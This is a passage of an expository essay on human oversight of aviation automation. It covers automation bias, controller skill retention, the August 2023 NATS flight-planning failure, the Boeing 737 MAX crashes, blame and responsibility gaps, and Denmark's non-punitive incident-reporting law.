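Gaube and colleagues write that oversight that people can't feasibly perform is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, because many organisations have basic backup systems for landing everyone safely. But a backup system only helps once somebody knows the main one has failed. In 2002, the controller at Zurich was using his radar in a backup mode that lacked the visual conflict alert, and he noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision.

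The template is not evidence that oversight works. Its designers tested whether it was practical to use for hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis, but did not measure whether anyone caught more errors afterwards. They warn that appointing overseers can create an illusion of control and leave those overseers to take the blame. A completed template can show that an organisation has given someone the job, but finding out whether that person can do it takes an experiment like Metzger and Parasuraman's.

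### Keeping the skill to take over

Oversight depends on people who still know how to do the work. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) describes a study in which NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hands-on flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that were usually automated, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a moving map or recognising that an instrument had failed.

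The distinction matters for air traffic control, where nearly all the skill is in the thinking. A controller who supervises an AI agent would still know how to issue a clearance, but might be slower to see which two aircraft needed one.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whom Gaube and colleagues cite, measured skill more directly. They studied doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths during bowel examinations, but looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. But the change appeared within months, in experienced specialists, which suggests that providers shouldn't assume skill will last for years.

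In Britain, controllers must work at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, a rule meant to prevent this kind of loss. The rule is simple to audit because the sign-on log already records the hours. It suits a job in which controllers practise their skills throughout their time at the desk. If an AI agent directed most of the flights, a controller could spend 14 hours at the desk and make very few decisions. The regulator would then have to decide whether supervising the agent counted towards the 14 hours.

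If time spent supervising the agent counted towards the 14-hour monthly minimum, the rule would keep controllers familiar with the sector but not practised at controlling it. If it didn't count, providers would have to schedule at least 14 hours of manual work for each controller every month, and would lose some of the capacity they bought the agent to provide. Even then, ordinary traffic would give controllers little practice at taking over after a failure. Hours also don't measure how well a controller performs, so a provider would do better to regularly test each controller on a sudden handover in a simulator and adjust the hours to the results.

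Bainbridge had recommended much the same combination. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator where that wasn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also expected this training to be expensive. The most successful automation rarely needs a person to step in, so its operators get the least practice at work and need the most training.

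### Which measures have worked?

Adding a second person is the most obvious safeguard, but it didn't help in a further experiment that Skitka ran for NASA. Pairs were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. This isn't conclusive for a sector team, in which the radar controller and the planner do different jobs and have separate reasons to look at the same aircraft. But it suggests that a provider shouldn't claim a safety benefit merely because two people could see the screen.

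Training did better in the same experiment. People who learned specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes followed fewer wrong instructions, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because trained people can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when an instruction is missing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their review that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, so a provider might expect training to reduce it somewhat but can't rely on training alone.

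For missed conflicts, a second automatic check that uses different data is more promising than asking the controller to watch more closely. Bainbridge wrote that people who have to notice a rare event quickly need artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She also warned that too many flashing lights would confuse them, and the frequent alerts in the Washington tower later did little to help.

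Showing people how an aid reached its advice has helped in some tests, including an experiment Wickens describes with an imperfect aid for resolving air traffic conflicts. But Cecil and colleagues (2024), cited by Gaube and colleagues, found that explanations did not reduce the harm done by incorrect AI advice when people were choosing job candidates. This may be because a controller can check the aid's display against the radar or what the pilot said. Someone choosing between candidates has no such independent evidence and can judge only whether the explanation sounds convincing.

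Designers can also make oversight less tedious. For three months, Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections made any difference. The researchers then added a filter that let the tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, and a way to share examples. The tutors found the filter made the work more stimulating, and they valued the contact with colleagues.

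The tutors remained unsure whether their corrections mattered because the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, and no change to the screen could fix that. Controllers who report bad advice would have the same doubt if nobody told them what the engineers did about it. The study recorded how the tutors felt about the work but did not count the errors they caught, so the benefit it found is to their morale. It is reasonable to guess that more interested overseers are also more accurate, and a provider could test this with the records it already keeps.

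## What must the organisation and the manufacturer answer for?

Controllers who report bad advice from a tool usually can't fix the tool, so they need somebody who can pay for a software change, take the tool out of service or make the manufacturer investigate. European and British rules therefore require every air navigation service provider to appoint an accountable manager, a named executive with the authority to ensure that the organisation can finance and carry out its work as the rules require. This manager answers to the regulator for the organisation's safety and remains accountable for any of the tasks he or she delegates.

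### From a report to a closing decision

The accountable manager must also keep the safety management system working. Under international standards, such a system has four parts: a policy that assigns accountability, a process for finding hazards and reducing their risks, checks that the reductions work, and training and communication.

Suppose a controller reports that the conflict tool has proposed a descent based on an outdated clearance. A safety specialist logs the report and estimates how likely and how serious a repeat would be. The specialist then passes it to a manager who controls the software or the procedure and who becomes the hazard's owner. The owner proposes a fix and a deadline, and restricts the tool in the meantime if the risk is too high to wait for the fix. Somebody other than the owner then examines the evidence, such as new test results and several months of logs. That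 person closes the hazard, asks for more work or accepts the remaining risk, and signs the decision with a reason.

The fix may also involve the equipment maker and the regulator. The provider specifies what it needs, decides whether the product suits its operation, and trains the people who use it. The maker designs, builds and tests the product and helps when it fails. The regulator approves the provider's safety management system and chooses which changes to examine. In 2023, for example, NATS notified the CAA of 101 changes, and the CAA audited 38.

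The failure of NATS's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 tested all these duties. Nobody was hurt, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. An independent panel investigated and reported its findings in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### One flight plan

At 08:32 on a bank holiday Monday, NATS received a flight plan for an airliner going from Los Angeles to Orly in Paris. NATS's software had to find the part of the route that crossed British airspace and pass the details on for display on controllers' screens. The plan was valid. EUROCONTROL had added extra waypoints (named points along a route) as a standard step before forwarding the plan.

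The software found where the aircraft would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them and they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. That code was in the original plan, but there it stood for Devils Lake in North Dakota. The software matched the wrong place and so put the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry.

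Because this was impossible, the software disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, all within about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them against equipment failures. But they ran the same software, so they had the same fault.

Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 on a busy day. Controllers also had four hours of stored plans, which became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times.

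The panel thought the system should have set the problem plan aside and continued with the others. NATS replied that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was affected or many, so stopping was the safest option. That may justify stopping the primary system, but it doesn't explain why the backup had to receive the same plan. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, agreed with hindsight that the designers should have prevented this.

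### Four hours before the supplier was called

NATS had four levels of engineering support. Level 1 engineers were always on site, and each could work on 50 to 60 systems. Level 2 engineers had deeper knowledge of about five systems and were on call at home during holidays. Level 3 engineers were design experts who worked office hours, and Level 4 was the manufacturer.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
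| 08:32 | Both systems stop; staff begin entering plans by hand |
| 08:59 | A Level 1 engineer tries to restart the software |
| 09:06 | The on-site team contacts the Level 2 engineer, who helps remotely |
| 10:12 | The Level 2 engineer agrees to come in |
| 10:45 | EUROCONTROL announces a limit of 360 flights an hour from 11:00 |
| 11:47 | The Level 2 engineer arrives |
| 11:53 | NATS contacts a Level 3 engineer |
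| 12:30 | The limit falls to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS calls Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | Frequentis Comsoft explains how to isolate the problem plan |
| 13:00 | The limit falls to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

The restarts failed because the flight plan that had stopped the software was still in a queue. An operator had paused incoming messages, but the pause applied only to new ones. Each time engineers reconnected the systems, the queued plan went through and stopped the software again. NATS found in its own investigation that staff believed no data was getting through and so wrongly ruled out a single flight plan as the cause. Frequentis Comsoft had built both the message system and the flight-planning software, and its engineers understood how the two interacted.

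Automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after NATS called the supplier. If NATS had called an hour after the failure and the work had gone equally fast, processing would have resumed at about 11:20. NATS would probably still have needed the first restrictions, but could have avoided the much tighter ones from 12:30. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, because by the time of the actual call NATS's engineers had already done work that helped the supplier rule out several possible causes.

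About 300,000 people had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least another 300,000 had shorter delays. Some passengers didn't get home until the end of the week.

### Duties that existed on paper

NATS had assigned somebody or something to nearly every task the failure required. The table shows why that was not enough.

| Duty | Arrangement | Why it couldn't be done quickly |
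|---|---|---|
| Take over from the primary system | Backup system | It ran the same software |
| Enter plans by hand | Seven terminals at Swanwick | A single printer supplied the incoming data, and staff had to convert its format |
| Restart the hardware | Level 2 engineer, on call within an hour | Remote attempts came first, and the journey then took 95 minutes |
| Diagnose an unfamiliar fault | Level 3 engineer | Nobody at this level was on the roster that day |
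| Get help from the maker | Level 4 support | The procedure set no time for calling, and NATS had no single controlled list of supplier contacts |
| Manage the incident | Separate operational, tactical and strategic teams | No one person was accountable for the whole incident |

Even after the supplier had found the remedy, the Level 2 engineer had trouble logging in because the server NATS had started first did not hold the password database.

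NATS's investigators considered it a positive outcome that staff had followed the escalation procedures. If staff did follow them, much of the delay came from the procedures, and the managers who approved them should answer for it. The procedures weren't the only cause, because members of the operational team had suggested contacting an expert or the supplier earlier but then remained absorbed in the technical problem.

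A single incident manager might have acted on those suggestions. NATS's investigators agreed but warned that one person could lose track of a complex incident. They also warned that if NATS always called the supplier early, the supplier's staff might become less responsive and NATS's own engineers might lose experience and confidence.

NATS calculated that keeping Level 2 engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel accepted that this might not be justified all year but saw a case for it in the busy summer period. A rule to call the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, after, say, an hour would cost far less. It would also have addressed the longest avoidable delay, because somebody could have made the call before the engineer reached Swanwick.

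### The specification, the code and the audit

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate waypoints. Its design guide described logic that would have handled them, but Frequentis Comsoft left that logic out of the code. NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and its tests mainly checked whether the overall result was right. The panel would have expected the supplier to test this function and NATS to check it before accepting the software.

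Both companies argued that the circumstances were too unusual for them to have foreseen in testing. NATS pointed out that the system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without encountering them. But in July 2024 NATS told the CAA that the 2018 version had contained a separate check that would have sent the problem plan to staff and continued with the rest. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS hadn't known about the check. The plans processed before 2021 were therefore poor evidence about the version that failed.

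NATS said its duties as a user did not extend to examining the supplier's code. The panel thought that was reasonable, but wanted NATS to review how it made sure that suppliers tested their software properly. It gave Frequentis Comsoft "a degree of responsibility" for the cause and placed ultimate accountability for quality control and risk on NATS. This division is sensible because a provider that can't inspect every line of code can still require the supplier to list the safeguards in each version and explain any that disappear.

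The CAA had audited neither the original system nor the 2021 change, because it correctly judged that a failure was unlikely to endanger aircraft. But its method for choosing audits gave little weight to how much traffic a failure would stop, and the panel recommended changing this. The panel also thought the CAA's resources looked limited for overseeing so many complex systems. After 2018, the team responsible for NATS had shrunk from three engineering inspectors to two, with some help from airport inspectors.

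### Who paid

The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Airlines bore about £65 million of this, although they hadn't caused the failure. NATS's penalty for missing its performance targets was about £1.8 million.

NATS argued that much larger liabilities might discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed because it thought that NATS's culture, its licence and the law firmly established safety as the priority. It recommended stronger financial incentives but rejected unlimited liability, which could exceed NATS's means and raise charges for airlines. For comparison, the owners of cables that connect offshore wind farms to the British grid can lose up to half a year's revenue for a major outage, with the loss spread over five years.

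NATS's worry is legitimate if a penalty depends only on how many flights NATS delays. A penalty for escalating problems slowly or failing to test backup arrangements would be safer, because NATS could avoid it without letting more aircraft fly.

### Closing the recommendations

NATS immediately filtered out similar flight plans and installed a permanent software fix within about three weeks. It later revised its incident command structure and, as part of its contingency planning, created the post of Traffic Volume Manager.

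In its report, NATS named an executive as the owner of each main recommendation. The Technical Services Director, for example, had to produce a controlled list of supplier contacts and guidance on when to call them. The entry for this task gives no deadline. The investigators found little readily available evidence that NATS had consistently completed actions from earlier incidents, audits and exercises. A report on an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, had criticised a lack of planning and coordination for major incidents.

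The panel made 34 recommendations to NATS, the CAA, the government, airlines and airports. For those addressed to NATS, the CAA asked for the same level of evidence it would need to close a safety finding from an audit. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) counted 32 recommendations as closed or integrated into continuing work. (NERL is the NATS company that controls en-route traffic.) The CAA had asked for more evidence on the other two, which concerned contingency arrangements and a forum for senior leaders, and it closed both in its *Addendum* (2026).

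It was right to keep those two recommendations open until NATS produced more evidence. The "embedded" category is less convincing. The CAA put the review of NATS's financial incentives in it, although the final decision isn't due until 2028. It also included closer oversight of how failures affect airspace capacity, although it was still trying to recruit the specialists to do that work. Both may happen, but a safety manager who closed a hazard because a plan existed would have no proof that the risk had fallen.

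The one partial test so far was another incident, on 30 July 2025. The CAA credited NATS's response with preventing a repeat of the 2023 disruption, though it also saw room for improvement. The aviation industry held its first joint exercise for major incidents in February 2025 and plans to hold one each year.

### What Boeing expected of pilots

An aircraft manufacturer has a more direct duty to the regulator than NATS's supplier had, because it must show that its design meets safety rules. Its case may depend partly on what pilots will do when something fails. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this reliance on pilots contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019.

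Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In a safety report published in September 2019, the NTSB said Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls, use the trim switches to relieve the force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had tested the movement in a simulator but hadn't simulated the sensor failure that caused it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about unreliable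 speed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

According to Boeing documents obtained by a committee of the US House of Representatives, a pilot typically reacted in about four seconds, but one who took more than ten might face a catastrophe. The safety of the design depended on the pilot meeting this time limit, just as the conflict tool's safety depended on a person checking its advice within the 40 seconds allowed.

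Airline pilots didn't know about the limit, or even that MCAS existed. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement, reasoning that the existing procedure covered its failure. This reasoning had some support. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew on the same aircraft had switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but they took several minutes to switch it off and had a third pilot in the cockpit. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but still lost control. Boeing had relied on pilots to contain the failure without giving them a realistic chance to prepare for it.

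In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. When a manufacturer makes a significant change to an existing airliner design, it must now assess the effects of failures on the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times. It must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment. In 2024 the FAA extended its rules on safety management systems to the main aircraft manufacturers, which must each name an accountable executive.

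The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and can't repeatedly push the nose down after a single event. Pilots also have to train for its failures. The second sensor is the most dependable of these changes because it prevents many failures that pilots would otherwise have to react to.

### When the operating company answers for software

Lacher and colleagues expect that when software alone keeps aircraft apart, the operating company will answer to the regulator. The company might buy traffic information or other services from an outside supplier, which would answer to the company for the quality of its service. The company would answer for choosing a competent supplier. If regulators began approving suppliers themselves, a supplier would answer to both the regulator and the operating company.

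Regulators would also need to specify what the operating company must achieve. A companion NASA paper proposes a measure called Required Conflict Management Performance. A regulator would use it to approve a company's software and to set the minimum distance its aircraft must keep from others, based on how well the system performed.

Lacher and colleagues accept that some accountability will remain ambiguous, and say people in aviation tolerate this today because they trust investigations to find out what went wrong and make sure somebody corrects it. That trust would be harder to justify with several suppliers. The August 2023 fault involved the connection between two systems, and NATS was lucky that the same company had built both. If two competing firms had built them, each might have correctly reported that its own product was working as designed.

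*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, an ASTM white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, considers what an operating company would need in order to answer for automated decisions. The company must be able to supervise the software, understand how it makes decisions, and configure it to follow company procedures. The manufacturer must define the limits of what the software can do. The paper calls for industry standards for this boundary between manufacturer and operator.

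Software updates make the boundary harder to draw. An airline that finds a flaw in one of its procedures can rewrite the procedure and retrain its pilots. If the procedure is part of the software, the airline may depend on the manufacturer to write and test a new version. Blanks and colleagues ask how manufacturers could do this quickly, but leave the question open. Until someone answers it, an operating company should at least have the power to stop using the affected function, so that it doesn't have to answer for a danger that only the manufacturer could remove.

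They also ask how a pilot could stay in command of several highly automated aircraft at once, and whether pilots could decide in advance how to use their emergency power to break the rules, by programming the aircraft's response. A company could then examine and test that response before any flight. But the company would have to foresee the emergency, and pilots have this power largely for emergencies that nobody has foreseen.

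Blanks and colleagues' comparison with outsourced maintenance also has a weakness. An airline knows which repairs it has ordered and can ask for records of them, but NATS had no reason to ask about a safeguard it didn't know it had.

### Deciding what automation is for

NATS staff had raised some of these problems more than a decade before the failure. In *An Organizational Study into the Concept of Automation* (2013), the psychologist Paola Amaldi of the University of Hertfordshire and Anthony Smoker of NATS describe a survey in December 2011 and two workshops in 2012.

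The survey, mainly of NATS officials, produced 14 problem statements. NATS had no agreed vision of how far automation should go, and different people expected different things from it. Project teams made unstated assumptions about which tasks people and machines would perform. Staff also doubted that controllers could return to manual work after a period of relying on automation. If they couldn't, "we might not have a mode to revert to".

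About 70 people from NATS and other organisations attended the first workshop. In one exercise, they listed ways to make automation less safe and less likely to succeed, then reversed the answers to produce recommendations. The most popular proposal was to define the controller's future role. At the second workshop, about 25 participants considered all the main problems priorities, but thought only the lack of an agreed vision needed immediate attention.

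Amaldi and Smoker concluded that NATS needed an explicit automation policy, covering its goals, values and costs and how it would deal with uncertainty and unintended effects. They argued that deciding project by project, according to what technology was available or which task needed help, would miss the effects on the whole operation. They called this a working hypothesis. They collected opinions, mostly from within one organisation, and didn't test whether a policy would improve safety.

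The August failure gives their argument some support. NATS's manual fallback was adequate for safety but could handle less than a tenth of normal traffic. NATS had good reasons not to expand it, because it estimated that even 80 per cent of the automatic capacity would have required about 200 more people and introduced more errors. But on the day, staff disagreed about how soon the loss of automatic processing would affect flights, and some thought they had most of the four hours covered by the stored plans. A useful policy would have made the choice explicit, for example by stating that manual entry was meant to protect aircraft already flying, that restrictions would begin after about two hours, and which executive had accepted the resulting disruption. Airlines could then have challenged that decision before the summer holidays, and engineers would have known how much time they had.

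## Who is blamed after an accident, and what does blame do to reporting?

Nobody was injured when NATS's flight-planning software failed in August 2023, so the review panel could divide the failings between two companies without a court asking who deserved punishment. After a fatal accident, prosecutors and bereaved families usually ask that question. Blame is narrower than accountability, because blaming people means judging that they should have acted differently. An airline can be accountable for a crash, by explaining it and paying compensation, even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Automation can distort judgements of blame by leaving nobody who deserves it, or by leaving a person at the controls who is blamed more than they deserve.

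### Nobody in control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they could control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine has a manual that describes how it will behave, so the operator takes over control from the manufacturer and is responsible for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible.

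A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are a necessary part of how it works, not a defect. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for such cases, in which nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed. He thought society would have to either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face the gap.

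Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning after delivery. The conflict tool's "model 17", by contrast, stays the same until the manufacturer replaces it, so engineers can test the same model that controllers use. They can't predict every output, but they can measure how often the model is wrong and state its limits. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might be to blame for selling it without proper warnings. That concession applies widely, because investigators mostly examine decisions of this kind, such as whether to release a product or rely on it. Somebody may well deserve blame for putting a system into service even if nobody deserves it for a particular strange output.

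Matthias also considered having an expert check each output and take responsibility for it. He rejected this for a cancer-diagnosis system because its makers intended it for places without an expert. A control room has an expert at every desk, so the danger there is that someone is always available to blame.

### The nearest operator

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation but harms the person nearest to it.

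Her main evidence from aviation is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The two pilots at the controls also lost the computer's usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of them pulled the nose up. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was extremely high, the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

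The French investigators cited the system's feedback and the crew's training as well as the crew's responses, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Elish adds that American courts have consistently upheld the pilot in command's final authority. Certification also places responsibility on the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

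Her point about certification is her best, because it doesn't depend on journalists. The conflict tool's sample log has the same bias. It records that the software's inputs and outputs were within limits and that the controller clicked after four seconds, so anyone looking for the part that failed would pick the controller.

The evidence for a general pattern is thinner, because Elish chose well-known accidents and didn't count how often operators take the blame. She writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so they deserved some of the blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which is known to have given six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the facts emerged slowly and the technicians couldn't see that anything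 was wrong. She limits her claim to public perceptions, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside.

In 2019, French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. A court acquitted both companies in 2023, having found some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). But on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum, 225,000 euros.

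The court faulted Airbus for underestimating how serious the sensor failures were and for being slow to inform airlines, according to its summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026). It also faulted Airbus for not introducing a stall-recovery procedure before the accident and for a cockpit display that didn't show the cause of the failure in the first seconds. It found that Air France had trained its crews badly for this situation and mishandled their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. It called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

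Both companies said they would appeal. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the judgement contradicts the earlier rulings and the public prosecutor's submissions. The fines amount to a few minutes of either company's revenue, but the conviction is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Elish's claim. It fits a weaker version, in which the operator is blamed first and other parties later, if at all. Here the companies were convicted 17 years after the crash. The word "solely" also seems to overcorrect, since the court itself cites experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.

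In September 2026 a Paris court fined the Spanish airline Swiftair the same amount for involuntary manslaughter over a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, as France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments can separate the effect of automation from the details of a particular accident. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical cases where a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a person or a machine, shared control of the car. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

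The second result supports Elish, but the first doesn't, because people were willing to blame a machine that was clearly the only one at fault. The conflict tool's outdated advice falls between these cases. Although it looks like two mistakes, the software calculated correctly from the clearance it was given, so observers might blame the controller even more.

Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient on the software in cars, and suggested that legislators set the standards instead. Their participants read short descriptions and had nothing at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of how newspaper readers and jurors first react than of how investigators judge after they spend a year studying the recordings.

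### Control that comes earlier

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, reply to Matthias that people can control a system without directing it at the moment it acts. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons but meant their account to apply more widely. They set two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. It must also respond when the facts are different. Software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs would fail this requirement. It gave good results only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

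The conflict tool has a similar fault, because it responds to the level somebody typed, not the level the pilot accepted. In a control room, tracking would therefore require tests in which the two levels differ, and the provider would have to decide whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail to track their more distant ones. For example, a tool might solve every conflict in its own sector by sending aircraft into the next sector, whose controllers are already overloaded.

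Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with drunk driving. A driver who is too drunk to control the car is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Likewise, a provider's executive can't control each output of model 17, but can be to blame for approving the model without finding out how it fails. This answers much of Matthias's argument if the executive could have found out.

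They also discuss a pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have somebody else check, that the system will allow what the job requires. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. If the pilot couldn't reasonably have discovered a fault, responsibility may trace back to the designers.

A controller could do that check when taking over the desk, with the tool's known weaknesses listed on the briefing checklist. At present, controllers pick up much of this knowledge informally from colleagues, as Procter and Rouncefield found. To satisfy the tracing condition, a provider should write the weaknesses down and give them to a named engineer who also knows how the model works. Otherwise nobody has both the controllers' knowledge of when the tool fails and the engineers' knowledge of why.

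A provider could satisfy tracing by training one person to understand the system without giving that person the power to withdraw it. Blame for an accident would then shift from the operator to someone more senior who also had little control over the system.

It is also hard to tell whether people have meaningful control or only feel that they do. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examines this by comparing drivers' questionnaire answers with measurements of their behaviour in partly automated cars. A provider could similarly compare controllers' opinions of a tool with the tool's logs.

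### Controllers and managers in court

Prosecutors have charged both controllers and managers. The table gives four cases that arose within about four years.

| Event | Whom prosecutors charged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, 1998: an airliner abandons its take-off because another is being towed across the runway | Three controllers | Found partly to blame in court, but not punished |
| Japan, 2001: two airliners narrowly miss each other, injuring about 100 people | A trainee controller and her or his supervisor | Acquitted in 2006; convicted on appeal in 2008, with suspended prison sentences; upheld in 2010 |
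| Milan Linate, 2001: a runway collision in fog kills 118 people | A controller and managers | Long prison sentences in 2004 for the controller and three administrators |
| Überlingen, 2002: a midair collision kills 71 people | Eight Skyguide employees | Four convicted in 2007; three suspended prison sentences and one fine |

The Japanese case closely resembles Überlingen. The trainee confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft to descend, the supervisor didn't correct the mistake, and one crew followed the instruction instead of their collision-avoidance advisory. The Japanese courts punished the trainee and the supervisor, whereas the Swiss court punished managers who had tolerated single-person night shifts. The controller at Überlingen never stood trial. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him at his home.

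Prosecutors pursued only controllers in two of these cases, but courts convicted managers in the other two, so the nearest operator is not always the one held responsible. The cases also show that the result depends heavily on the country. After the Italian sentences, FlightGlobal commented that their severity "smacked of scapegoating" and would teach aviation staff to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

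Some evidence for that prediction comes from the Netherlands. Eric Kroese, the head of the Dutch air navigation service provider, said that controllers' reports of incidents fell by half after the Amsterdam prosecution. "We are still suffering because of it," he told a workshop, according to Moxon, a FlightGlobal journalist. The court hadn't punished anyone, so the prosecution alone seems to have been enough to discourage reporting. But Kroese's organisation employed the three controllers and had an interest in discouraging further prosecutions, and there are no monthly counts to show how soon after the prosecution reports fell.

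### Denmark changes the law

The evidence from Denmark is better because its aviation regulator published counts of incident reports. In 1997, the country's freedom of information law required the regulator to release the reports' contents. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). Disclosure apparently deterred many people from reporting, even without any new punishment.

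In 2001, the Danish parliament voted unanimously to change the law so that pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports had to report safety occurrences, and failing to do so became an offence. In return, the state promised not to prosecute people on the basis of what they reported. It also became an offence for the authorities to disclose a report.

According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a person must report within 72 hours to gain immunity. Immunity does not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only by reporting it too. Since neither can rely on the other's silence, both have a reason to report.

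At Naviair, the Danish air navigation service provider, the supervisor puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. Most of the investigators still work as controllers. The investigators may give a reporter's name to management only for gross negligence, substance abuse or doubts about competence. Naviair can still retrain reporters or take them off a position, but not as a punishment. A controller might still experience the decision as punishment, but colleagues won't take it to mean that the controller was at fault.

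| Measure | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | Halved between 1996 and 1998 | 3,617 in 2002; about 3,700 a year on average to early 2007 |
| Reports of flight operations, mainly from pilots | Baseline | Up by more than 75 per cent in two years |
| Air traffic control reports | Many types of occurrence never reported | About 870 in 2002 |

The 2002 total and the rise in flight reports come from a Danish paper, ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The air traffic figure is 24 per cent of the 2002 total.

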